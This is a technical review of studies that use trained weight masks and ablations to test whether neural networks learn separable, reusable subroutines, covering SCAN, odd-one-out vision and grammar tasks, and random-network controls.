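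Csordás and colleagues consider two explanations for this. The network may have learned the right procedure, including a general way of doing something twice, but connected "jump" to it poorly because it had too little evidence that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "run". Or it may have learned only to recognise the patterns of words that call for each move, without learning a procedure, so that each new kind of command needs new weights.

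Both of these explanations predict failure, so test scores can't distinguish between them. To remove the shortage of evidence, the researchers first trained an LSTM and a transformer on a random sample of all kinds of command, including combinations with "jump", and froze the weights. They then trained a mask on the training set of a restricted split and tested the masked network on that split's test set.

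If the network has general rules, a mask trained on the restricted set of commands should preserve them. "Walk twice" requires the rule for "twice", and "jump" requires the move JUMP, so a mask that keeps both should still allow "jump twice". But accuracy on the held-out combinations dropped sharply. Masks trained on the full range of commands did not cause such a drop, so mask training alone does not explain it. In the LSTM, the "add jump" mask removed almost half of the final-layer weights leading to the JUMP output.

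Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network had weights for particular combinations even though the same rules govern all of them. This network had seen "jump" in all sorts of commands, so a lack of evidence about the word could not be the whole explanation. They do not deny that a lack of evidence contributes when a network trains only on the restricted set.

They found the same thing with the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level problems written out as text. They trained transformers separately on five kinds of problem: adding or subtracting decimals, solving linear equations, differentiating, sorting numbers and collecting the terms of polynomials. They trained each network on easy, medium and hard problems, but its mask only on easy ones. In all five cases, the masked network did worse on hard problems than the full network or one with a mask trained on every level.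 The size of the drop is difficult to interpret, because the hard sets may include some easy problems that the masked network can still solve.

### What the lost weights might have been doing

Whether lost weights indicate missing rules depends on the size penalty. Keeping a weight adds λ to the loss, so the mask drops any weight that contributes nothing on the restricted split. This would remove a weight that stores a memorised pattern for "jump twice", but it could also remove part of a perfectly uniform rule.

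A simple network could translate "walk", "run", "look" and "jump", with or without "twice". It has four weights, one per word, that write the word's move in the first output position. Four more write the same move in the second position when "twice" is present. The network treats all four words the same way. Suppose a mask is then trained on every command except "jump twice". The training commands use all four first-position weights, since "jump" alone uses one of them, but only three of the second-position weights. The mask removes the unused weight, and the masked network translates "jump twice" as a single JUMP.

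Csordás and colleagues could rightly reply that this network lacks reuse, because each word has its own weight for repetition. They could also rightly say that it would not have generalized from the restricted split, because training on that split would never have set the missing weight. These points support the practical side of their conclusion, but they do not establish their suggestion that the solution resembles pattern recognition. The experiment can show that some weights matter only for certain combinations, but not whether those weights store separate patterns or apply the same rule to different words.

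The penalty may also favour a shortcut. Suppose fifty weights normally help to produce JUMP wherever it can occur, but ten are enough for the one-word command "jump". A mask trained on the "add jump" split would keep those ten and discard the other forty, however general the original mechanism was. So the removal of many weights to the JUMP output is consistent with memorised patterns but is not strong evidence for them.

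Masked networks may also fail on longer commands and harder problems because training a mask on short examples doesn't favor keeping weights that handle late positions in a sequence or delay the end of the answer. Position causes much of the difficulty on SCAN's length split. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) later tested transformers without masks on several versions of this split. With a length cutoff of 27, a standard transformer got 30 percent of the longer test commands right, and one that encoded the distances between words got 100 percent. With a cutoff of 22, the same change raised accuracy only from 0 to 20 percent, so position was not the whole problem. Better settings also raised accuracy from 72 to 96 percent on new combinations in a list-editing task. The masked transformers in the earlier study were closer to the weak baselines, which may explain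 some of their failures.

Csordás and colleagues checked whether masking had changed how the networks worked. They masked only the early or only the late layers of several networks, including the SCAN transformer, and left the other layers whole. In nearly every case performance fell only slightly, so the masked layers still worked with the unmasked ones. They also report that the masked SCAN networks did better on the held-out combinations than networks trained from the start on the restricted split. So some of the weights the mask kept must have been useful beyond the commands the mask was trained on, which would be surprising if every combination had its own separate weights.

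Lepori and colleagues object that the study never tested for the individual operations in the SCAN task. Each mask corresponds to a set of commands that involves many operations, and none was meant to isolate a general "repeat" operation that turns "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. To look for one, an experimenter would train a mask on repetition across many words, remove the resulting subnetwork, and check that single commands still worked while repeated ones failed. The imaginary network above would pass this test, since its four second-position weights handle only repetition, but it would fail the test that Csordás and colleagues used.

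The objection shows only that a "repeat" module could have been present. Even if one were found, it might use separate weights for separate words, so the question of reuse would remain open. Later work on string editing does find circuits that tasks share.

### Why reuse may be hard to learn

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks learn the same function twice because they have difficulty moving data. To use one adder for both sums, a network must bring either pair of numbers to it in the same format and then send the result to the correct output. They call this routing. An ordinary network has no separate machinery for routing, so the weights that move the data also transform it. To pass values along unchanged, the weights must have a special arrangement, such as an identity matrix.

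Training does little to favor that arrangement. As the two-layer linear networks in the first section showed, a later layer can undo a reversible mixing of its inputs without changing the output. The network can therefore encode the two pairs differently and learn a separate adder for each code. This would explain why copying the input and output weights immediately produced a shared adder.

Csordás and colleagues doubt that attention solves the problem in transformers, even though it moves information between positions. In a × b + c × d, a transformer could apply the same multiplier at two positions in one layer. In a × b × c, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which normally has its own weights. Attention also moves whole vectors of values and cannot send just one part of a vector to a particular module inside a layer.

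In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) tried to make routing easier by giving every layer of a transformer the same weights, adding a gate that can pass a position's values on unchanged, and changing the attention to favour the nearest match. They tested the network on a task that requires looking up a symbol in a table, looking up the result in another table, and so on. After training on chains of up to five lookups, it was 100 percent accurate on chains of nine or ten, compared with about 13 percent for a standard transformer. It also reached 98 percent accuracy on nested sums and products deeper than any in training.

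Longer chains of familiar steps differ from new combinations of steps, however. *CTL++* (2022), by the same three researchers, divided the lookup functions into two groups. In one version of the task, each training chain used functions from a single group, and the test chains alternated between the groups. The Neural Data Router exceeded 95 percent accuracy in only 32 percent of runs.

The researchers then compared the network's internal codes for each symbol. In a run that failed, the two groups of functions produced the symbol 6 in different codes, so a function could receive a code for 6 at test time that it had never received in training. Runs that succeeded had one code for each symbol across both groups. The routing explanation predicts the kind of mismatch found in the failed run. However, an LSTM that read the chains in both directions succeeded in every run without a gate or other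 special routing mechanism, so not all standard networks have difficulty with routing.

In *Block-Operations*, Dietz and Klakow (2024) tested the explanation on an adapted double-addition task. Their networks had to give the last digit of the sum of either the first or the second pair of digits. The first pair could contain any digits. In training, one digit in the second pair was always between 0 and 4 and the other between 5 and 9. A network that used one adder for both pairs would have learned the additions missing from the second pair by training on the first.

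Ordinary feedforward networks of every size scored 0 percent on the missing sums, which is worse than guessing, because the restricted training had taught them to avoid the correct answers. For example, when one number is 7, adding a number from 0 to 4 always gives a last digit of 7, 8, 9, 0 or 1. Adding a number from 5 to 9 gives one of the other five digits, which training had never paired with that 7.

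Dietz and Klakow also built a network that divides its values into blocks and can copy a block without changing it. It averaged about 20 percent on the missing sums, but 25 of 240 trials reached 100 percent. With the most favourable design, 9 of 12 trials did. They take the perfect scores to mean that these networks had learned to reuse one adder. The network also has another advantage on this task, because its way of averaging blocks suits operations like addition in which the order of the numbers does not matter. A variant without that advantage did worse overall but showed the same general pattern. The ability to copy data therefore seems to make reuse possible, but most of the networks that had it did not learn a common adder.

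## Odd-one-out tasks: subnetworks for parts of a rule in vision and language models

In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues looked directly for single operations, which the SCAN masks had not isolated. Each of their tasks combined two known subroutines.

Liu and colleagues treat the two studies together as mixed evidence on modularity. The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Csordás and colleagues' most negative results concern reuse, which Lepori and colleagues did not test. They instead tested specialization by training a separate network on each task and asking whether its two subroutines occupied different weights.

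### Rules about shapes

In an odd-one-out task, the network receives four pictures, three of which follow a rule, and has to pick the one that breaks it. Random guessing is correct 25 percent of the time. The network isn't given the rule, so it has to learn from the training answers which differences between pictures matter.

The pictures come from a benchmark that Zerroug, Vaishnav and colleagues introduced in *A Benchmark for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2022). Their program draws scenes of closed outlines and controls nine basic relations, including inside, contact and count. Count refers to how many shapes there are, and Lepori and colleagues call it number. Of the benchmark's 103 rules, 9 use a single relation and 94 combine several. Lepori and colleagues used three combinations: Inside-Contact, Inside-Number and Number-Contact.

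The program generates the shapes at random rather than drawing them from a fixed set, so memorizing particular pictures helps a network little. If the network uses a template, the template has to be fairly abstract, something like "a small outline touching the inner edge of a larger one". The odd picture breaks the rule only through the relations in the rule, so an experimenter can choose which of the two conditions it violates.

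Zerroug and colleagues tested for decomposition by taking networks that scored above 80 percent on a combined rule and testing them on the separate relations without further training. Accuracy fell. They concluded that these networks can transfer skills from simple rules to combined ones but do not learn a combined rule by splitting it into its elements. That conclusion is based on behaviour, and a small worked example below gives a reason to doubt it.

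### Rules about grammar

For language, Lepori and colleagues replaced the four pictures with four sentences. They adapted sentence templates from Marvin and Linzen's *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018), which used them to generate about 350,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical sentence and one ungrammatical one. A template has slots, such as one for a singular noun and one for a singular verb, and a program fills them with every allowed word. Changing one slot from singular to plural makes the sentence ungrammatical without changing the rest of it.

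One group of tasks concerns subject-verb agreement. In "the farmer near the parents smiles", the verb has to match "farmer", not the closer noun "parents", so "smile" would be wrong. The other group concerns reflexive pronouns, such as "himself" and "themselves", which have to match the noun they refer to. Linguists call that noun the antecedent and the relation between the two words anaphora. In "the manager that the architects like doubted himself", the pronoun refers to the manager, so "themselves" would be wrong even though "architects" is plural.

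Agreement is a comparison between two words, which can both be singular or both be plural. The tasks turn it into a pair of conditions by fixing the number. In the singular version of the subject-verb task, a sentence follows the rule if its subject and verb are both singular. Either word can break the rule in the odd sentence, just as either relation can break Inside-Contact in an odd picture. The two subroutines then check whether the subject is singular and whether the verb is singular.

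This makes the tasks easy to analyse, but it also means a network can succeed on the singular version without comparing the two words, provided it can find each of them and notice a plural where there should be none. A subnetwork that passes the tests may therefore only detect the number of one word, rather than judge agreement in general. Finding the right word still takes some grammar, because a network that reacted to any plural noun would wrongly react to "parents".

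Memorizing word sequences is also not enough to handle subject-verb agreement reliably. Marvin and Linzen tested a model that predicts each word from stored sequences of up to five words. It got only 79 percent of the simplest agreement pairs right, because many combinations of subject and verb never occurred in the 90 million words of its training text. An LSTM trained on the same text got 94 percent.

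### Two test sets and a toy network

Lepori and colleagues divided the test examples by the condition that the odd item breaks. For a mask trained to find "inside", the target-subroutine test contains sets that a network can solve by checking "inside", and the other-subroutine test contains sets that it can solve only by checking "contact". They ran the subnetwork and the ablated model on both tests.

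Suppose a toy network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers. Here the list is (inside, contact), and each number is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A picture that follows the rule has the embedding (1, 1). To measure how similar two pictures are, the network multiplies their first numbers together, does the same with their second numbers, and adds the products. It then picks the picture with the lowest total similarity to the other three.

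In an inside set, the odd picture is (0, 1). Each regular picture has a similarity of 2 with each of the other two regular pictures and 1 with the odd one, for a total of 5. The odd picture has a total of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the network picks it. In a contact set, the odd picture is (1, 0), and the same sums give the right answer.

If we keep only the first coordinate, the inside set becomes 1, 1, 1, 0, with totals of 2, 2, 2 and 0, and the network is right every time. The contact set becomes 1, 1, 1, 1. All four totals are 3, so the network can only guess, and its accuracy is 0.25. If we instead remove the first coordinate and keep the second, the network is right every time on the contact set and its accuracy on the inside set is 0.25.

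A template network might have a single entangled unit that is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The unit's values are then 1, 1, 1, 0 for both kinds of set. Keeping the unit gives perfect accuracy on both, and removing it leaves the network guessing on both, so accuracy doesn't differ between the tests in either case.

A network could also have an inside coordinate, a contact coordinate and a unit for the combination. Keeping only the inside coordinate gives accuracies of 1.0 and 0.25, as in the modular network. But removing it doesn't lower accuracy, because the combination unit still marks the odd picture in an inside set.

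| Toy network | What remains | Accuracy on inside sets | Accuracy on contact sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coordinates | Inside only | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Separate coordinates | All but inside | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| One entangled unit | The unit | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One entangled unit | All but the unit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Coordinates and combination unit | Inside only | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Coordinates and combination unit | All but inside | 1.0 | 1.0 |

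The last two rows are relevant to the real results, where a network can match the prediction for keeping a subnetwork but miss the one for removing it. Such a network has a separable part for "inside" but doesn't depend on that part alone.

The toy network also shows why training a mask for inside favors removing whatever computes contact, even apart from the penalty on size. When Lepori and colleagues train this mask, contact varies freely among the four pictures. Suppose the embeddings are (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the last picture is the odd one because only it lacks a shape inside another. The totals are 4, 4, 2 and 2, so the picture that lacks contact ties with the one that lacks inside, and the full network cannot pick the odd one. Dropping the contact coordinate leaves 1, 1, 1 and 0, which singles out the last picture.

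This bears on Zerroug and colleagues' negative result. The toy network is fully modular, yet it gets that set right only half the time, because its last step still treats a difference in contact as a reason to call a picture odd. Zerroug and colleagues note that chance variation in an irrelevant attribute can make the wrong picture look like the outlier, and they gave networks trained on several rules at once a label that identified the rule. A network trained on a combined rule may therefore do badly on a single relation because it still uses the other relation to choose the odd picture, rather than because it lacks a separate part for the one being tested.

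### Which networks could do the tasks

For the picture tasks, Lepori and colleagues analysed ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50. Both are convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters and build up larger patterns over about fifty layers, but the wide version has more units in each layer. For the sentence tasks, they used BERT-Small, a smaller version of the language model BERT. They trained three copies of each network from different random seeds and ran the mask search three times on each copy. The repetition matters because a single division of the weights could be a fluke, which would make it weak evidence of what this kind of network usually learns.

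They also tried vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and use attention to move information between them, but excluded these models because they failed the tasks and so had no solution to break into parts. Zerroug and colleagues had seen the same weakness. With 1,000 training examples for each rule and no pretraining, their vision transformer averaged 35 percent across the benchmark, against 45 percent for ResNet50. They suspect the patches are the cause, because an outline without texture is hard to piece together from fragments.

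Vision transformers can learn some relations between shapes. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) took transformers pretrained on large image collections and trained them to judge whether two coloured shapes were the same. Two kinds of pretrained network reached at least 97 percent accuracy. However, the researchers placed every shape within a single patch or a block of four, so the networks could avoid most of the piecing together that Zerroug and colleagues blame. We therefore cannot infer from this result whether these transformers could have learned Inside-Contact, or whether their solution to it would have been modular.

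*Break It Down* says in a footnote that the trained networks scored above 99 percent on their tasks, but it lists an accuracy of 75.9 percent for one unmasked ResNet50 copy on Inside-Contact. This copy did better than a network that had learned only one condition, which would score 62.5 percent on a test divided equally between inside sets and contact sets, by getting all of one half right and a quarter of the other.

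A network that has learned only one of the two conditions can look modular in one of the experiment's two tests. Suppose it has learned "inside" but not "contact". Keeping only the "inside" subnetwork gives 1.0 on inside sets and 0.25 on contact sets, as structural compositionality predicts, even though the network has no second subroutine. The removal test exposes the problem because the ablated model scores 0.25 on both kinds of set, while a modular network would still do well on contact sets. A partly trained network has a milder form of this problem, and its differences between the two tests are harder to interpret than those of a network that has mastered both conditions.

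### Results on the picture tasks

Inside-Number gave the strongest evidence for structural compositionality. The subnetworks did better on the condition targeted in the mask search, while the ablated models did better on the other condition. This reversal is hard to explain by one condition being easier.

This is a stronger result than Csordás and colleagues found for addition and multiplication, where only one of four removals left the other operation mostly working. Separation is also more impressive here because an Inside-Number network has to check both conditions in the same pictures, using the same input units and giving a single answer, whereas an addition problem never needs multiplication.

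On Number-Contact, some subnetworks and ablated models did not follow the predicted pattern. The contact subnetworks in the three models kept about 42, 4 and 32 percent of the weights that the mask could remove, so only one fits Lepori and colleagues' description of the contact subnetwork as small. In two of the three models, the contact subnetwork was larger than the number subnetwork.

This difference in size affects how we should interpret the ablations. Removing 4 percent of the weights is fairly precise, and if it changes little, the network may have a second way to check contact. Removing 42 percent can disturb much more than contact, so damage to number would be hard to interpret. But if the network can still judge number, that result is more striking after the larger removal than after the smaller one. The tenfold difference also makes it doubtful that the searches found the same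 kind of subnetwork in each model.

Number and contact might be hard to separate because a network can solve the task without distinguishing them. Suppose the rule requires three shapes, two of which touch. The touching pair forms one connected figure, so a picture that follows the rule contains two figures. Adding a fourth shape that touches nothing makes three figures, and so does separating the touching pair. A network that only counted connected figures would detect both kinds of odd picture. A search for separate number and contact subnetworks would then find nothing, even though the network was solving the task systematically.

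That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of shortcut works for Inside-Number. A network that counts only the outlines not enclosed by another would count two when there are three shapes with one inside another. It would count three if the inner shape were moved out or a fourth shape were added outside. The results on Inside-Number suggest that the networks did not rely on this shortcut, so further experiments are needed to establish that they relied on its counterpart for Number-Contact.

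Even when the tests succeed, they show which sets a subnetwork can solve, but not how it solves them. Zerroug and colleagues suspect that networks handle plain counting through shortcuts, such as adding up the pixels in the picture. A subnetwork that measured the amount of ink could pass as a "number" subnetwork as long as more shapes meant more ink. It would still be a separable part of the network, so the claim of structural compositionality would stand, but the label "number" would overstate what it can do.

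### What pretraining changed

Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiments with pretrained networks, which had been trained on a large, general collection of data before learning the odd-one-out tasks. In language, the pretrained networks showed modularity more consistently than networks trained on the tasks from scratch. In vision, pretraining had no clear effect.

The improvement in language plausibly comes from BERT's pretraining, although the experiment does not test this. That pretraining consists largely of filling in missing words. To fill in a missing verb, the network needs the number of its subject, and to fill in a missing subject, it can use the number of the verb. Because this happens in millions of sentences with different structures, a general way of reading the number of each word would be useful. When BERT later learns the odd-one-out task, both subroutines are already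 there, and it only has to connect them to the new answer. A network trained from scratch learns the two conditions together from the start, so separate subroutines would help it less.

Pretraining on pictures may require less of this kind. It can still help with the tasks themselves. Zerroug and colleagues pretrained ResNet50 on a million unlabelled pictures from their benchmark, which raised its average accuracy after 1,000 examples per rule from 45 to 68 percent. That gain reflects how quickly a network learns to answer correctly, whereas Lepori and colleagues compared how finished networks are organised. A network could easily improve in one respect without changing in the other.

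Two of the three pretrained copies of BERT-Small failed to learn the singular version of the reflexive-pronoun task, with accuracies of 65.5 and 63.5 percent. Evidence that a pretrained network solves this task in a modular way can therefore come from one copy at most, and the evidence that pretraining helps in language comes mainly from the other tasks.

The two failing scores are close to the 62.5 percent expected of a network that has learned one condition and guesses on the other, if the test is split equally between them. The pronoun condition would probably be the easier one to learn, because "himself" and "themselves" are different words wherever they appear, while checking the antecedent requires working out which noun the pronoun refers to. An overall score cannot confirm that a network learned only one condition, since it could also reach 65 percent by being moderately good at both.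 Separate accuracies for the two kinds of set would show which explanation is right.

It is also odd that pretrained networks sometimes fail this kind of task, since the pretraining text is full of reflexive pronouns. Further training did not always get BERT-Small to apply whatever it had learned about them to picking one sentence out of four.

### Symbols, named subroutines and new combinations

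Lepori and colleagues draw a conclusion for the old dispute about connectionism. In their published summary, they suggest that neural networks may be able to learn compositionality, and that specialized symbolic mechanisms would then be unnecessary. As a point about engineering, the results give this real if uneven support. Nobody designed ResNet50 with a component for "inside" or a component for "number", yet ordinary training produced weights that experimenters could remove for one while leaving much of the other intact. Anyone who argues that such parts have to be built in must explain why they sometimes appear anyway. (To check that the masks had not created these functions themselves, Lepori and colleagues ran a control on networks with random weights.)

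The results do less to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about systematicity. Each network learned a single rule, so its "inside" subnetwork was only ever combined with one other subnetwork. The experiment does not test whether a network could take the subnetwork for "inside" from one rule and combine it with the one for "contact" in another. The masks also do not isolate the step that joins the two results. The toy network joins them by adding the products, which would work for any two coordinates. In the real networks, this step could be equally simple or could involve a good deal of entangled processing, and the ablation results would look much the same.

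The researchers acknowledge that someone must name the subroutines in advance. This is reasonable for tasks that a program generates from known relations, but nobody has a list of subroutines for most of what large networks do. The method also looks for separation between weights, but functions can be separate in other ways. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) reports functions that share the same neurons but occupy different directions in a layer's activity. A failed search on Number-Contact is therefore weak evidence that the two functions are inseparable.

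The other limit that Lepori and colleagues state is that they did not test compositional generalization. Their test pictures and sentences were new but used the same kinds of combination as the training examples. They left open whether a network with more separable subroutines handles unseen combinations better. Kumon and Yanaka later took the discovery of modular solutions as a reason to look for a subnetwork that generalizes to such combinations.

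*Beyond the Doors of Perception*, which all three of the original researchers worked on, offers some early evidence on the point. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues trained vision transformers on coloured shapes, with each shape appearing in only two colours. They measured how well they could replace a network's internal colour information with that from another picture without disturbing the shape information, and vice versa. They tested transformers with five kinds of pretraining and one with none.

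Networks in which the two properties were easier to replace separately did better on unseen pairings of shape and colour, but they also did better on familiar pairings and on entirely new shapes and colours. The correlation may mean that separable parts help with new combinations, but it is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that some kinds of pretraining produce better networks overall.

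## Whether the mask finds a module or creates one

Training a mask can produce a working subnetwork from a network that has learned nothing. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) gave networks random weights, kept those weights fixed and trained only the masks. One of the masked networks classified 65 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. So when a mask search finds a subnetwork that checks for "inside", the network may already have contained it, or the search may have assembled it from the available weights.

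The effect also appears in larger networks. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, used Wide ResNet50, one of the networks in the odd-one-out experiments. They gave every weight in a layer the same size and a random sign, then kept the 30 percent of weights with the highest scores. A weight's score rose whenever its contribution pushed the next unit's total in the direction that lowered the loss. The resulting subnetwork classified 73.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same as ResNet-34, which has slightly more weights, all trained in the usual way. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built every layer of a translation network from a single layer of random weights, with a different mask each time. With pretrained word embeddings, the network reached 98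 percent of a trained transformer's score on one benchmark and 92 percent on another.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a task needs a connection of strength 0.55, and a random network offers five parallel connections with strengths 0.83, −0.41, 0.27, −0.66 and 0.12. A mask that keeps the first, second and fifth gives 0.83 − 0.41 + 0.12 = 0.54. Ramanujan and colleagues make the general argument by counting subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the probability that none of S subnetworks is good enough is about (1 − q)^S. A network of 100 weights has about 10²⁹ subnetworks that keep half of them, so even if only one in 10²⁰ were good enough, there would be about a billion good ones. The formula wrongly treats overlapping subnetworks as independent, but *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later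 proofs that establish the conclusion for sufficiently large networks.

Good masks are still rare among all masks. In Christopherson and colleagues' experiments on pictures of clothing, a trained mask that kept about a fifth of the random weights got 83 percent right. Random masks that kept a tenth got 9 percent, which is no better than guessing. The masked network's accuracy therefore comes from training the mask. Lepori and colleagues' masks for ResNet50 had between 19 and 28 million entries, which gave mask training ample capacity to create an ability in the same way.

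### The random-network control

To test whether mask training alone could explain their results, Lepori and colleagues repeated the search on ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks with random weights. Keeping the subnetwork gave much the same result as before, with the subnetwork doing better on the condition it was trained for than on the other. This is expected, because mask training favours that difference whatever the weights did beforehand.

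Removing the subnetwork, however, reduced the random ResNet50s to chance on both conditions. The random BERT-Smalls often remained better at the condition whose subnetwork had been removed, which is the opposite of what a modular network should do.

The researchers then tested whether trained and random networks differed. In the table below, a z above 1.96 or a χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level, meaning a gap that large would arise less than one time in twenty if the networks did not really differ.

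| Network and task | Condition | Subnetwork kept (size of z) | Subnetwork removed (χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, Inside-Contact | Inside | 1.36 | 2.44 |
| ResNet50, Inside-Contact | Contact | 1.73 | 1.17 |
| ResNet50, Inside-Number | Inside | 1.92 | 29.20 |
| ResNet50, Inside-Number | Number | 1.41 | 48.95 |
| ResNet50, Number-Contact | Contact | 0.51 | 57.47 |
| ResNet50, Number-Contact | Number | 0.26 | 0.54 |
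| BERT-Small, subject-verb | Subject | 2.13 | 19.17 |
| BERT-Small, subject-verb | Verb | 2.61 | 70.08 |
| BERT-Small, reflexive pronouns | Pronoun | 2.46 | 122.64 |
| BERT-Small, reflexive pronouns | Antecedent | 0.24 | 17.87 |

In ResNet50, keeping only the subnetwork never distinguished trained networks from random ones. Removing it distinguished them in three of the six conditions, which were both conditions in Inside-Number and the contact condition in Number-Contact. For Inside-Contact, the task Lepori and colleagues use to explain structural compositionality, trained networks did not differ significantly from random ones on either measure. The tests could have missed a real difference, since each task had only three trained networks and one of the three for Inside-Contact had not learned the task properly.

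The argument for modularity therefore depends on ablation. Mask training adjusts which weights are kept until they perform the task, but it never runs the rest of the network. If the rest can still detect contact after the "inside" subnetwork is removed, that ability must come from the network's original training.

Ablation is also a much harder test to pass. Lepori and colleagues tested whether the difference in their trained networks was zero for 16 combinations of network, task and condition. Keeping the subnetwork gave a significant difference in all 16, but removing it did so in only 8. Even Inside-Number, the best case in ResNet50, was not significant under ablation in Wide ResNet50, with χ² values of 2.95 and 2.50.

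The control is weaker than it looks, because a random ResNet50 could not check contact before the removal and so could not have kept that ability afterwards. It does show that the architecture and the mask search don't produce the ablation pattern on their own. But the main alternative explanation is that a trained network with an entangled solution could also produce the pattern, and the control doesn't test this. A better comparison would be a network that solves the task and is known to be entangled, perhaps because someone built it that way.

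A further complication for BERT-Small is that the random networks tend to show the opposite of the predicted effect, so a trained network can differ from them without showing any selective damage. This seems to happen in the "verb" condition, where χ² is 70.08 against random networks but only 1.70 against zero.

Lepori and colleagues also pruned their three Number-Contact ResNet50s, keeping only enough weights to solve the task, and repeated the whole analysis. The results closely resembled those for the full networks. A pruned network has fewer unused weights from which a mask could create a module, so this is modest evidence against the masks creating the modules, although Number-Contact already had the most mixed results of any task.

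### Do repeated searches find the same weights?

If a mask uncovers a part that already exists, repeated searches should tend to land on the same weights. Lepori and colleagues checked this in one ResNet50 trained on Inside-Number, chosen because it appeared modular and because both masks started at the same layer. They trained three masks for each condition and computed IoU layer by layer:

| Masks compared | Lowest layer | Highest layer |
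|---|---|---|
| Three "inside" masks | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Three "number" masks | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| "Inside" against "number" | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The "inside" masks from the three runs are nearly identical, which is strong evidence that the search is repeatable but weaker evidence that there is only one mask to find. The runs used the same settings, including the same starting score for every weight, so they may have followed the same path to one of several possible masks. Christopherson and colleagues found that searches in random networks are sensitive to the starting scores. Varying those scores would be a more demanding test.

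The "number" masks agree much less, but removing them still damaged number selectively. Perhaps number judgements depend on a small set of weights that the masks share, and the other weights in each mask are unnecessary. The penalty was light enough to allow this. At λ = 10⁻⁸, keeping all 19.4 million weights would add only 0.19 to the loss, while guessing among four pictures gives a loss of 1.39. Alternatively, the network may have several partly overlapping routes to the same judgement. Removing only the weights common to all three masks would help to decide between these explanations. Under either one, it would be a mistake to call any one mask's weights the "number" module.

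Lepori and colleagues take the low overlap between conditions as support for modularity, but the way they measured overlap matters. They compared only the weights that all three masks for a condition had kept. The "inside" masks kept about 5 million weights each and largely agreed on which ones to keep. The "number" masks kept about 3 million each and largely disagreed, so the set of weights common to all three must be much smaller.

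Suppose the other set has 1.5 million weights and the "inside" set has 5 million. Even if the "inside" set contained all 1.5 million, IoU would be only 1.5/5, or 0.3. Two random selections of these sizes would have an IoU of about 0.06, which is typical of the convolutional layers, so the two conditions seem to share about as many weights there as they would by chance. That is consistent with separate mechanisms, but the overlap figures add little to the ablation results, and they come from one network chosen because its ablation results were good.

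The wider objection is that many masks can produce the same behaviour, so finding one is weak evidence of how the network works. This objection has less force against structural compositionality than against a full account of the mechanism, because the hypothesis only needs some set of weights, not necessarily a unique one, whose removal makes the network fail on one condition but not the other. But any one of an astronomical number of sets can satisfy the hypothesis, which makes it easier to confirm than it sounds, so it matters how the researchers found the set they tested.

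### Choosing among 24 settings

For each trained network and each condition, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 versions of the mask search, combining two learning rates, four starting scores and three choices of the layer at which masking began. They discarded any version whose subnetwork scored below 90 percent on the task used to train the mask. From the rest they kept the version with the largest ablation effect on validation data, which is the ablated model's accuracy on the other condition minus its accuracy on the target. They then ran the search three times with those settings and reported the results.

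The ablation gap is therefore both the evidence for the argument and the criterion for selecting masks. If the 24 versions for an entangled network gave ablation gaps scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the largest gap would average nearly 20 points.

Fresh test data remove only the part of this bias that comes from luck in the validation examples. Some settings may reliably cause lopsided damage. For instance, masking only the last layers may happen to hurt performance on "number" more than on "inside". This damage would recur on new data and in all three repeat runs.

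The procedure is defensible because Lepori and colleagues were asking whether a separable subnetwork exists, and searching widely and keeping the best candidate is a sensible way to look for one. Reproducible selective damage is also a real property of the network, however the researchers found it. I expect the selection mostly inflates the size of the effects and the share of networks that look modular, rather than creating effects where there were none.

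Lepori and colleagues did not run a separate search for the random networks. They reused the settings picked for the corresponding trained network, so they compared the best of 24 attempts on a trained network with a single attempt on a random one. This may matter little for ResNet50, since no setting could give a random network's remainder an ability it never had. It could matter more for BERT-Small, where the ablated random networks often scored well on one condition and a search might have found settings that reversed the pattern.

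A fairer control would run all 24 versions on every random network and apply the same selection rule. Better still, the experimenter could choose the settings using only the subnetwork's accuracy and size, and save ablation for the final test. Shuffling the masks would also help. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, describe a check from pruning research that randomly rearranges a mask within each layer. Some pruning methods fail it, apparently because they find only how many weights each layer needs, not which ones. A version for ablation would remove as many weights from each layer as the mask does, but choose them at random. Later experiments on GPT-2 do something similar. If the damage were just as selective, the particular weights in the mask would not explain that selectivity.

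### Training the remainder to fail

Some newer methods include the ablation result in the training objective. One of them is DiscoGP, which masks both weights and the connections between modules. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) adapts it from text to speech. Its loss has a term for reproducing the full network's answers, a term for circuit size and a "completeness" term, which is lowest when the remainder, the network without the circuit, gives every possible answer the same probability. With four answers, a remainder that gives each a probability of 0.25 has a completeness loss of 1.39, while one that gives 0.97 to a single answer and 0.01 to each of the others has a loss of 3.46. Training therefore moves weights into the circuit until the remainder does no better than chance.

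The completeness term is useful because an ordinary mask may leave a second copy of a subroutine outside the circuit, whereas this term pushes both copies into it. But once training has made the rest of the network fail, that failure is no longer evidence that the network depended on a module. The search could also cause the failure by including a few weights that every task needs. The term does not determine whether the remainder can still do a different task, so a test of selective damage would still be informative.

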